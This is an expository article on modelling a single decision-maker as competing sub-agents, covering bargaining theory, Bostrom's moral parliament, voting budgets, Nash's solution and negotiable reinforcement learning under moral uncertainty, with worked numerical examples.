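# Bargaining and voting among competing sub-agents inside one decision-maker

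## Why model one decision-maker as several

A person, an organisation or an AI system often has several aims but only one budget. One way to study how it chooses is to model it as a group of sub-agents, parts that the model treats as having their own aims and choosing their own moves. The sub-agents share one budget and one set of actions, so they usually cannot all get what they want. The theories of bargaining, voting and games that economists built for groups of people then apply to a single decision-maker. Philosophers have used this approach mainly to study moral uncertainty, in which someone must act without knowing which moral theory is correct. Economists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use related models for other purposes.

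### One budget, two sub-agents

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a donor called James who could fund work against poverty or work for animal welfare. James is unsure how much animal suffering matters morally, though he has no relevant doubts about the facts. He gives some credence (degree of belief) to a moral theory on which the poverty work is enormously better, and some to one on which the animal work is enormously better.

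The figures in this example are invented. James has $100,000 and finds the two theories equally likely. One sub-agent, Poverty, represents the first theory, and another, Animals, represents the second. Each has a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is by that sub-agent's own standard. It gets one point for every $1,000 that goes to its own cause and none for money that goes to the other. (Saying that Animals "wants" something means that it would raise this number.) Each also has a weight, its share of power, which here equals James's credence in the theory it represents. Because the weights are equal, James can let each sub-agent direct $50,000. Each sub-agent spends its half according to its policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Two possible policies are "always fund my own cause" and "match whatever the other puts into a shared project".

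Suppose the decision-maker can also fund a shared project, such as eradicating a disease that harms both people and animals. Every $1,000 spent on it is worth 0.7 points to each sub-agent. The table lists points for Poverty first and Animals second.

| | Animals funds its own cause | Animals funds the shared project |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty funds its own cause | 50, 50 | 85, 35 |
| Poverty funds the shared project | 35, 85 | 70, 70 |

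Going from 50 points each to 70 points each is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one sub-agent better off and none worse off. The sub-agents will not reach 70 points each if each reasons alone. Suppose Poverty expects Animals to fund the shared project. Poverty then gets 70 points by joining in and 85 by keeping its money for its own cause. If it expects Animals to hold back, it gets 35 points by funding the project and 50 by holding back too. Holding back is better for Poverty in both cases, and the same is true for Animals. The top left cell, where both hold back, is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no sub-agent can gain by changing only its own. Both would still prefer the bottom right cell, where both fund the shared project.

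This reasoning is adversarial in that each sub-agent predicts the others' moves and chooses its best response to them. It doesn't require hostility. The Poverty sub-agent isn't hostile to animals, but its choice still leaves the Animals sub-agent 20 points short of what a binding agreement would have given it.

Sub-agents can also find it harder to compromise when they can predict each other well. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built software agents in which each moral theory was a sub-agent with a limited budget of votes, and trained the sub-agents by trial and error to get the most out of those votes. In one test, a runaway trolley was heading for a crowd. The agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or stop it by pushing one man onto the track. A utilitarian sub-agent, which counted all harms alike, preferred pushing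 the man. A rule-based sub-agent, which counted only harms the agent itself caused, preferred doing nothing. Diverting the trolley was the natural compromise, but the trained system almost never chose it. Instead, whichever sub-agent had the higher credence got its first choice. When Ecoffet and Lehman repeated the training so that neither sub-agent had information about which of three possible theories it was up against, the system sometimes chose the compromise. These were tiny grid worlds and the training was not always stable, but the result fits the table above.

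### The alternative: one agent with weighted goals

A simpler design has no sub-agents at all. The decision-maker scores each action by every theory, multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, and adds up. In Ecoffet and Lehman's notation the single reward is

R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ is that theory's utility (or "choice-worthiness") for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Philosophers call the rule maximising expected choice-worthiness. No part of this agent has a strategy. Poverty's utility is one term in a sum, and a term in a sum cannot predict anything, hold back its money or make a threat.

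This works well for James at first. Giving everything to one cause scores 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the shared project scores 70, so the single agent funds the shared project without any negotiation. More generally, if every weight is above zero, any Pareto improvement raises the sum. The action with the highest sum therefore leaves no Pareto improvement available, but competing sub-agents may choose an action that does.

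Adding the two theories' utilities requires a common scale. If one theory's utilities are measured in units a million times smaller than the other's, its numbers are a million times larger and dominate the sum. The invented figures hid this problem by treating a point for Poverty as equal to a point for Animals, but James does not know the exchange rate between them. Bargaining and voting models try to avoid needing that rate by giving each sub-agent a fixed amount of power and letting it decide where to use it.

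Weighted sums also tend towards extremes. Without the shared project, but with the same common scale, the sum sends the entire $100,000 to poverty if James's credence in the poverty theory is 51%, and to animals if it is 49%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that at 51% the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for what bargainers would agree to, instead splits the money 51 to 49, if failing to agree would leave each theory with its worst available outcome. Weighted sums can also rule out compromises that cannot be divided. If such a compromise gives each theory 45% of what its favourite option would, no choice of credences or exchange rate makes a weighted sum pick it over both extremes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object to this because they find it intuitive that such middling options can be right. This is less clear than it seems,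 since a fair coin toss between the extremes would give each theory 50% on average.

A split budget also doesn't prove that anyone bargained. If each extra dollar does less good than the last, maximizing a weighted sum of the theories' utilities will often split the money too. If each theory's utility is the logarithm of what its cause receives, the weighted sum gives the same 51 to 49 split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that their bargaining formula ranks dividing the pot and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it equally, which doesn't match what people who like to split their donations have in mind. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of the weighted sum is a better theory than bargaining.

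### Bostrom's parliament

The best-known model of this kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's internal parliament. Newberry and Ord date the idea to 2006 and say that Bostrom developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom published a short sketch of it on a blog in 2009. A later forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, reproduces the sketch and a follow-up comment by Bostrom, and invites readers to formalise the idea.

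You list the moral theories you find possible and give each a probability. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues, then vote, and you do what the parliament decides. To stop a bare majority from taking everything, Bostrom added that the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes (a rule now called proportional chances voting). This gives even a large party reason to make concessions to a small one. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

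Bostrom's example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness. The utilitarian delegates concede nearly every other issue in return for support on the one they care about most. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to existential risk research.

Bostrom called the proposal "far from a complete formal model". He wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates but had not fully specified what that meant. He also had not defined how the parliament sets its agenda (which options come to a vote, in what order and in what bundles). Both gaps can change the outcome. If James's agenda lists only "everything to poverty" and "everything to animals", the shared project never comes up. If Animals may threaten to fund a campaign against the poverty charity unless Poverty gives up some of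 its money, the outcome depends on who can make the worse threat, and credence no longer measures each delegate's power.

A commenter on the forum post found another weakness. Suppose the only decision is between options A and B. A is vastly worse than B according to one theory, but a tiny bit better according to another that is slightly more probable. A wins because the delegates have nothing to trade. A minority can win the issues it cares about only if it can give way on others.

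In the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves objects that the sketch specifies neither the bargaining procedure nor the voting procedure. Newberry and Ord later settled on proportional chances voting, but they left the agenda largely to common sense and did not give a full formal specification. They also noticed that the weighted sum is itself a kind of parliament, in which delegates honestly score every option, the highest total wins, and nobody may make deals or vote strategically. On this view, the two models differ in what the delegates are allowed to do.

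### Three uses of the model

People model one decision-maker as several sub-agents to advise someone who is morally uncertain, to design a machine, or to describe how a mind or an AI system works. Each use has its own test, and a model that passes one may not pass the others.

Newberry and Ord use a parliament of imagined delegates to advise a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In their example, a diner named Kira has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs count but clams do not, 10% that all animals count, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. If she followed her most likely theory, she would order the pork pie, but her parliament would probably settle on the lentil curry, to which no delegate strongly objects. The delegates are not meant to be real parts of Kira's mind, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt likewise call talk of theories bargaining "only metaphorical".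 Because the model is judged by whether its advice is consistent and sensible, the modeller can stipulate almost anything, including delegates who wrongly believe that a lottery will decide the vote.

An engineer has less freedom, because a sub-agent that learns will exploit whatever raises its reward. Ecoffet and Lehman could not just assume that their sub-agents were ignorant of each other, so they had to randomise the opponents in training. Engineers judge a design by how well the machine performs, and splitting an agent up can help. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023) compares simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables in balance, some with a separate sub-agent for each need and others pursuing a single aggregate measure of success. The divided agents explored without any special prompting and coped better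 with changing surroundings and a growing number of needs. The paper adds that the same principles "may also explain" why people have long described humans as having multiple selves. That is possible, but a simulation in which a divided agent does well is not evidence that the brain is divided in the same way.

One reason to model a decision-maker as several is that the model may describe how decisions are made. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014), in *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, model brain systems that compete for limited resources. Each system has private information about how much it needs, and a coordinator allocates the resources. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, explains self-control as a bargain between a person's present and future choices, in which people predict their later behaviour from what they do now. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the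 temptation of bad habits* describes an experiment in which people chose between a smaller, sooner food reward and a larger, later one. They leaned more towards the larger reward when one choice fixed the outcome for five weeks. Ainslie's account would predict this result, but the experiment tests only one component of the account. The same paper calls the proposed processes "difficult to study empirically", because expectations and preferences affect each other.

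An AI system's reasoning can look like an argument without there being a conflict of aims, and the two are easily confused. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of several language models on 8,262 problems. These included DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. With length held constant, R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain questions that the model went on to answer, and about 21 points more likely to contain shifts of perspective. Kim and colleagues also trained smaller models with rewards only for correct answers in the right format, and these models developed conversational habits too. Training for one goal can therefore produce many voices, and those voices need not have aims of their own or any share of power to lose.

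*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats a network's output as a weighted pool of several sub-agents' probability distributions. One of its theorems is that two sub-agents with different distributions can both gain from pooling only if there are at least three possible outcomes. The theorems establish which coalitions could exist, but not that a given trained network contains one. The sub-agents also do not play against each other, since the framework combines their utilities in a weighted sum.

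### The order of the work

Whatever the use, some parts of the model have to come before others. James must name the members before he can divide power among them, and he needs their shares of power before he can work out what they would agree to or how they would vote. Both results depend on the agenda, so he next has to ask who gains from how the options are listed and bundled. He should then look for undermining, because a sub-agent that keeps losing may do better by weakening its rival than by arguing for its own cause. He checks for consistency last because that requires comparing whole decisions. This year's grant may look fair by itself but be inconsistent with last year's.

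## Naming the sub-agents and giving each a share of power

### What counts as one sub-agent

James's model had two sub-agents, but he could easily have listed more. He may doubt whether fish matter as much as pigs, or whether health does more for a poor family than income. Each doubt splits a theory into versions that could each have their own sub-agent, and there is no obvious place to stop. Some decision rules give a different answer when the number of sub-agents changes, even if nothing else about James has changed.

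Newberry and Ord describe a person who has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. The person finds ten slightly different versions of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each version has 9%. Under My Favourite Theory, the rule that people should follow the single theory in which they have most credence, this person must follow egoism. They may then have to do something they are 90% sure is wrong, even when they are 90% sure that another option is permissible. A parliament avoids this problem if its delegates vote as individuals, because ninety delegates for utilitarianism cast the same votes as nine for each of the ten versions, provided the versions agree about the choice.

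The general requirement, clone independence, is that splitting one sub-agent into identical copies that divide its weight between them must not change the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash bargaining solution meets this requirement. It multiplies the sub-agents' gains together, each raised to the power of that sub-agent's weight. A sub-agent with weight 0.9 and gain x contributes x^0.9. Ten copies with weight 0.09 contribute x^0.09 each, and the product of their contributions is also x^0.9. Weighted sums meet the requirement too, since ten contributions of 0.09x add up to 0.9x.

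Splitting one theory into two versions can change the outcome of a vote, depending on how the voting system uses credences. Ecoffet and Lehman consider an agent that can divert a trolley or do nothing, with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rule-based theory. Under quadratic voting, a budget of b gives a vote of strength √b. If each theory's budget equals its credence, utilitarianism has a vote of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 against √0.4 ≈ 0.63, and the agent diverts the trolley. But if the designer splits the rule-based theory into two versions with 20% credence each and the same preference here, their combined vote is 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89, and the agent does nothing. The designer can prevent this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards. The vote is then 0.6 against 0.4 before the split and 0.6 against 0.2 + 0.2 after it.

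Clone independence covers only exact copies, and real versions of a theory disagree about some choices. Suppose each of the ten utilitarianisms ranks a different charity first, and the charity with the most votes wins. Egoism's choice wins with 10%, although each utilitarian version might prefer any of the other nine versions' charities to egoism's choice. The versions could prevent this by agreeing on one charity beforehand, but the result would depend on whether the rules let them make deals.

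Splitting a sub-agent can also change who counts as a winner without changing the decision. In the framework of Lee and colleagues, several different sub-agents can replace one without changing the pooled result, as long as their weights add up to the original's and their views combine to give the original's. But the original can gain from joining the pool while one of its parts loses. James might find that Animals gains from a deal but the part of Animals concerned with fish loses, so a Pareto improvement for two members may not be one for three. Lee and colleagues also prove that any sub-agent in their framework can be split into any number of distinct sub-agents, so James can't use the mathematics to work out how many he has.

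Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, defends a strict test. Two theories count as versions of one theory only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. The philosopher William MacAskill had objected with the case of someone almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. This person doesn't know how much more, so their credence splits among many versions, each with less than they give to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism then wins even where every version of prioritarianism opposes it. Gustafsson replies that if those versions obviously belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. That is fair, but it doesn't supply the grouping. (Gustafsson rejects My Favourite Theory anyway, because of how it handles a series of choices.)

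MacAskill offers a more usable test, which Ecoffet and Lehman adopt. Theories whose utilities share a scale are merged into one "virtual" theory, which adds their utilities weighted by credence. Ten utilitarianisms that measure happiness in the same unit become one member with a 90% share. Only members whose utilities James can't add together need to bargain or vote. This seems the best default, but James should still list a theory separately if he wants to know whether a deal harms it, or if it makes different predictions about the facts.

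### Forms of power

James next decides each member's endowment, which is what it holds before any deal. Suppose he now has 60% credence in the theory behind Poverty and 40% in the theory behind Animals.

If power takes the form of seats, Poverty has 60 out of 100. Under majority rule it wins every vote unless Animals has something to trade. With three or more members, seats give members a reason to form coalitions. A member can't get more seats by claiming that more is at stake, which Newberry and Ord consider an advantage of the parliament. It can show that one vote matters more to it than another only by trading.

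A vote budget removes that last limit, because a member can spend little on one decision and a lot on the next. In the trials by Ecoffet and Lehman, sub-agents that faced a single trolley problem spent all their votes on it, however many people were on the track. When they faced two in a row and didn't know how many people the second would endanger, they sometimes saved votes if the first endangered few. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that budgets may encourage a sub-agent to create emergencies that drain its rival's budget, but they did not test this.

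Giving each sub-agent a share of the money is simpler. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) starts from the intuition that someone with x% credence in a theory should spend x% of their resources as it recommends. Poverty gets $60,000 and Animals gets $40,000. This protects minority views and works well when the causes neither help nor hinder each other. It gives no guidance when the choice can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley.

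Giving each member a share of power can also go badly wrong when the members' actions combine. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. One theory values all the animals equally, and another values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. The rescuer can use bricks to protect one shaft fully, or leave both alone and save some animals in each. Spreading the bricks over both shafts washes debris in and kills all the animals.

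| Action | Value if all animals count equally | Value if a canary counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If each sub-agent gets half the bricks and puts them where its theory recommends, they end up with the outcome both rank last. In a second case, a donor gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, and their effects cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that sub-agents need to take account of one another's spending and also be able to cooperate.

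Money raises a further problem if James's credences change. Suppose Animals has saved its $40,000, Poverty has spent its $60,000, and James then becomes more confident in Poverty. If he moves some of Animals' savings to Poverty to match his new credences, he penalises Animals for saving. A member that expects to lose credence therefore has a reason to spend early.

James could instead give Poverty a 60% chance of sole control and Animals a 40% chance. If the members can't bargain before the draw, the winner has no reason to compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine two theories that each give 100 points to their favourite action, none to the other's favourite, and 99 to a third action. The draw never selects the third action. They also imagine a theory with 0.1% credence that favours a disastrous action, such as shutting down the internet forever. If the agent draws again at every step, this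 theory has about a 63% chance of winning at least once in 1,000 steps. Drawing once for a whole policy reduces the danger, but if many machines were built separately, each would still make its own draw. Letting the members bargain before the draw would also help, for the reason Bostrom gave.

A veto gives a theory with 1% credence the same power to block a decision as one with 60%, so members have an incentive to hold out for concessions. Bargaining models include a mild form of veto, since they allow a deal only if every member does at least as well as it would with no deal.

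The last form is authority over one domain. Animals might decide what James eats and Poverty where he donates. Neither needs to negotiate over small matters, but each has an incentive to ignore costs outside its domain. If Animals fills the kitchen with expensive meat substitutes, Poverty has less to give away. The members will also argue about which domain a new decision belongs to, and the sizes of the domains may have little to do with James's credences.

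### Utilities on different scales

Adding up the utilities would avoid all this, but James has no common scale for comparing utilities across theories. A theory's utilities represent only its preferences, including its preferences among gambles, and multiplying them all by ten or adding 50 to each doesn't change those preferences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore assume that no theory has a privileged zero point and that there is no privileged unit for comparing theories.

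Ecoffet and Lehman used the trolley problem to test how rescaling a theory's numbers affects a weighted sum. Utilitarianism gives diverting the trolley −1 and doing nothing −X, where X is the number of people on the main track. The rule-based theory gives diverting −1 and doing nothing 0. With X = 5 and equal credences, diverting scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1 and doing nothing scores 0.5 × (−5) + 0 = −2.5, so the agent diverts the trolley. Changing the rule-based theory's −1 to −10 leaves its preferences the same, and neither theory contains a reason to choose one number over the other. But diverting then scores −5.5, so the agent does nothing.

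Gustafsson shows that the problem remains even for two theories that seem easy to compare. Total utilitarianism values the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism values the average. A seemingly natural exchange rate treats a unit of one as equal to a unit of the other. In a world of eight billion people, this rate would give the average view almost no influence over most choices, because giving one person an extra unit of well-being adds 1 to the total and one eight-billionth to the average. Gustafsson finds every other rate arbitrary and even less plausible.

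Ecoffet and Lehman instead propose a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its utilities. In their version, all theories get the same voting budget and use it up by the same rule when they vote, and the system then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence. Another option is to rescale each theory's utilities so that all have the same spread. Changing the rule-based theory's −1 to −10 would then not increase its influence.

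If thousands of lives are at risk according to one theory and the only problem according to the other is a white lie, the first theory's sub-agent still gets no more power overall under this principle. It can only choose to use its power on this decision instead of others. Many people find this troubling in a one-off decision. Gustafsson would answer that the complaint assumes an exchange rate between the theories, which nobody has, and that without one it makes no sense to say more is at stake on the first theory. Newberry and Ord think the restriction is useful, since it stops a theory with tiny credence from dominating decisions by assigning huge importance to everything.

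A common scale may also exist but be hard to find. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking people what they would do in a range of cases and inferring the scale from their answers. If that worked, James could merge all his theories into one virtual theory and would not need sub-agents.

### Sub-agents with different beliefs

So far the members have disagreed about what matters but agreed about the facts. Sets of views in philanthropy and joint owners of a machine often differ on both. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when everyone has the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy (one that allows no Pareto improvement) maximises a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the form such a policy must take when beliefs differ. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, developed the result, and Desai, Critch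 and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows it.

In this example, Poverty and Animals have equal weights again, and James has 100 units to give away. He will first see a signal, either R or B. Poverty is 90% sure it will be R, and Animals is 90% sure it will be B. Each one's utility is the number of units it gets. They can split the units evenly and get 50 each, or they can bet, so that Poverty gets all 100 after R and Animals gets all 100 after B. By its own beliefs, each expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 units from the bet. Both therefore prefer it, although it adds no units to the total and will leave one of them with nothing.

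A rule with fixed weights never ranks this bet above all the alternatives. If the weights differ at all, the heavier side gets everything whatever the signal, as in the earlier 51% example. If they are equal, every division ties, so the rule could produce this bet only by luck.

Critch and Russell give an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they bet the whole cake on its colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With fixed weights, the robot always shares the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, so each gets 20. Outside that range, one of them always gets the whole cake and the other expects 0. At the two boundaries, the robot may mix sharing with giving one person everything, but the other still expects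 no more than 20. So every choice of fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

The correct rule follows from rearranging a sum. Before any evidence arrives, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights, where E₁ and E₂ are expectations by each sub-agent's own beliefs. Each expectation is a sum over the possible signals, and each term contains the probability that the sub-agent gives to that signal. Collecting the terms for one observation, o, shows what the policy must do after seeing it. It must choose the action a that maximises

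w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a]

Each sub-agent's weight is now multiplied by the probability that the sub-agent gave to what happened. After R, Poverty has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Animals has 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one, so Poverty gets the units. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, but here the result determines whose aims the agent serves as well as whose forecasts it trusts. If both sub-agents gave the observation the same probability, the probabilities cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

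The new weights carry over to later decisions. If James has another 100 units next year and sees no further signal, Poverty gets those units too, because it still has nine times the weight of Animals. The sub-agents could agree to bet only the first 100 units and split the second 100 evenly, but each would then expect 90 + 50 = 140, compared with 180 from the full bet. Three R signals in a row would make the ratio 729 to one, if each sub-agent treats the signals as independent. Diminishing returns make the allocation less lopsided. With logarithmic utilities, for example, a ratio of nine to one means a split of 90 to 10.

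Desai and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid world. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. The second party's beliefs gave eight successful moves in a row a probability of only about 0.17, so after eight successes the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had given that a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and no later evidence could restore it.

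Desai and colleagues also estimated how the second party, which lost, would rate its prospects along the way. Its expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. A party in that position may want to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell note that the deal helps only if both sides uphold it after the bet is settled, and James has no court to enforce one between his sub-agents.

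The result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs. A sub-agent that could misreport its beliefs would sometimes do so. In the logarithmic case, suppose Poverty pretends to be only 50% sure of R. It then gets about 83 units after R instead of the 90 it would get by being honest, but about 36 after B instead of 10. Its expected utility, calculated from its true beliefs, goes up.

A deeper objection is that Alice and Bob agree to the cake bet only because they want opposite things and expect opposite things. Whatever the true probability of red, their expected utilities from the bet add up to 30, while sharing gives them 40 in total, so at least one of them is making a mistake. Economists call this spurious unanimity. It matters more for one person than for two owners of a robot, because James has an overall view of his own. If he thinks red and green are equally likely, the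 bet gives each side an expected 15 and sharing gives each 20, so he has good reason to refuse a bet that both his sub-agents want.

Recent work in economics tries to respect real agreement without endorsing spurious agreement. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, let each person hold a set of probabilities and prefer a policy only if it does at least as well on all of them. In one of their examples, a reform gives both Ann and Bob 30 in one state of the world and −70 in another. Its expected value is −10 if the good state has a 60% chance and −40 if it has a 30% chance. Ann may reject the reform because of the first figure and Bob because of the second, but they want the same thing, so the group should reject it too. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), explains that Kurata and Nakamura's original,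 broader principle has the same problem as the ordinary Pareto principle. A weaker principle leads to workable rules, in which every combination of the members' beliefs has a counterpart among the group's beliefs.

These rules give the group beliefs of its own, whereas negotiable reinforcement learning lets each member keep its own beliefs and bet on them. If James first settles on one probability for each signal and makes all his sub-agents use it, they have nothing to bet on, so fixed weights are enough.

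## Working out what the sub-agents would agree to

### The parts of a bargaining problem

Poverty has a weight of 60% and Animals has 40%. To work out what they would agree to, James has to specify a bargaining problem, which consists of the feasible options, each sub-agent's utility for every option, the weights, and a disagreement point, which is what happens if the sub-agents fail to agree. The feasible options include lotteries. If James can fund either cause, he can also toss a coin to choose between them, and each sub-agent's utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for the two results.

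A classroom game shows why the disagreement point matters. In the lecture slides *The Bargaining Problem*, Housman (2025) has pairs of students divide $10 and a bag of chocolate. If they fail to agree, student A gets $4 and student B gets nothing. If we ignore the chocolate and assume each student's utility is the number of dollars they get, agreeing is worth an extra $6 to the pair. The standard solution divides that gain equally, so A gets $7 and B gets $3. A gets more only because A would also get more if the talks failed.

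The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution: the deal that gives the highest product of the two sides' gains. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the example of Bill and Jack, who barter their possessions without money. In the best deal, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him in total, for a pen, a toy and a knife worth 20 to him. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him for things worth 9. Their gains are 12 and 5, and no other barter gives a higher product than 12 × 5 = 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher total but a product of only 56.

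### Nash's formula

Why multiply the gains? Nash's argument is that only this rule meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues state as axioms:

- Scale invariance: multiplying one bargainer's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the outcome.
- Pareto optimality: the agreement leaves no Pareto improvement available.
- Symmetry: bargainers in identical positions get equal utility.
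- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

To prove this, we rescale each bargainer's utilities so that disagreement is worth 0 and the option with the largest product of gains is worth 1 to each. No option can then give the two bargainers more than 2 in total. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that option and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is supposed to be the maximum. All the options therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the bargainers and has one edge on the line where their utilities add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1). The actual options are a subset of the square that includes (1, 1), so the independence axiom requires the same choice from them.

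The independence axiom is the easiest to doubt. Removing a bargainer's best possible outcome might reasonably lower what that bargainer holds out for, even if nobody expected that outcome. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Pareto optimality can be replaced in the proof by a requirement that each side do better than it would with no deal.

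James's sub-agents have unequal weights, so he needs a version without the symmetry axiom. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the standard one, which chooses the option a that maximises

Πᵢ (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(a) is sub-agent i's utility for option a, and dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point, so the bracket is its gain from the deal. The exponent pᵢ is the sub-agent's weight, and Π multiplies the terms for all the sub-agents together. The formula applies only to options that leave no sub-agent worse off than disagreement would.

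Suppose Poverty gets a share s of the money and Animals gets the rest, each one's utility is proportional to its share, and disagreement is worth 0 to both. James then maximises s^0.6 × (1 − s)^0.4. A little extra money raises the logarithm of this product at a rate of 0.6/s if it goes to Poverty and 0.4/(1 − s) if it goes to Animals. The product is largest when these rates are equal, at s = 0.6, so Poverty gets 60% of the money and Animals gets 40%, in proportion to their weights. A different utility function or disagreement point could change this split.

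The result changes when there is a good compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two theories, with the disagreement point at (0, 0). The bargaining formula selects the middle option over the other two and over every lottery whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. A weighted sum would select it over the same range if the two scales were comparable. Outside that range, the two rules differ. At a weight of 0.8, the weighted sum selects the first theory's favourite, while the bargaining formula gives a one-in-three chance of that favourite and a two-in-three chance of the compromise.

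Rescaling one side's utilities doesn't change the order of the options. If Animals' numbers are all ten times larger, its gain from every option is also ten times larger, so every product goes up by the same factor (10^0.4 in this case). Adding a constant has no effect either, because it raises uᵢ and dᵢ equally. The formula therefore doesn't require an exchange rate between theories.

### What happens without a deal

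When two people bargain, there is usually some fact about what each would do if they walked away. There is no such fact about two theories in James's head, so whoever builds the model has to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss three candidates:

- Random dictator: James draws one sub-agent, with chances equal to the weights, and does whatever it likes best.
- Worst outcome: each sub-agent gets the lowest utility that any option would give it, even if no single option is that bad for everyone.
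- Doing nothing: James leaves things as they are.

Kaczmarek and colleagues add a fourth, in which each sub-agent spends its own share of the resources as it likes. They call this the Moral Marketplace Theory, because the sub-agents start with property and trade only if both sides benefit. They set the shares by credence and then use Nash's original formula, without exponents.

The choice matters a good deal in an example from Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. A banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours charities for future generations. If h is the fraction of her donations that goes to health, the Health sub-agent's utility is √h and the Future sub-agent's is 1 − h. The square root makes Health risk-averse, so it values a guaranteed 36% of the money as much as a 60% chance of all of it (√0.36 = 0.6).

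| If they fail to agree | Utility for Health, Future | Share that Health gets by bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 0.60, 0.40 | about 50% |
| Worst outcome for each | 0, 0 | about 43% |
| Nothing is donated | 0, 0 | about 43% |
| Each spends its own share | 0.77, 0.40 | 60% |

(Lloyd also gives about half for the worst-outcome version, but maximising h^0.3 × (1 − h)^0.4 gives three sevenths.) Health loses money in the first three rows because it would accept a small certain share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share of the budget. With the fourth disagreement point, Health loses nothing, because it already has its 60% and no deal would improve on that for both sides. This version gives a proportional split whenever the causes are unrelated and no theory likes gambling.

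The disagreement point also affects how often a compromise wins. In the three-option example, replacing (0, 0) with the random dictator shrinks the range of weights for which the formula picks the middle option with certainty, from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.44–0.56. The draw already gives each theory a fair amount in expectation, so the compromise adds less.

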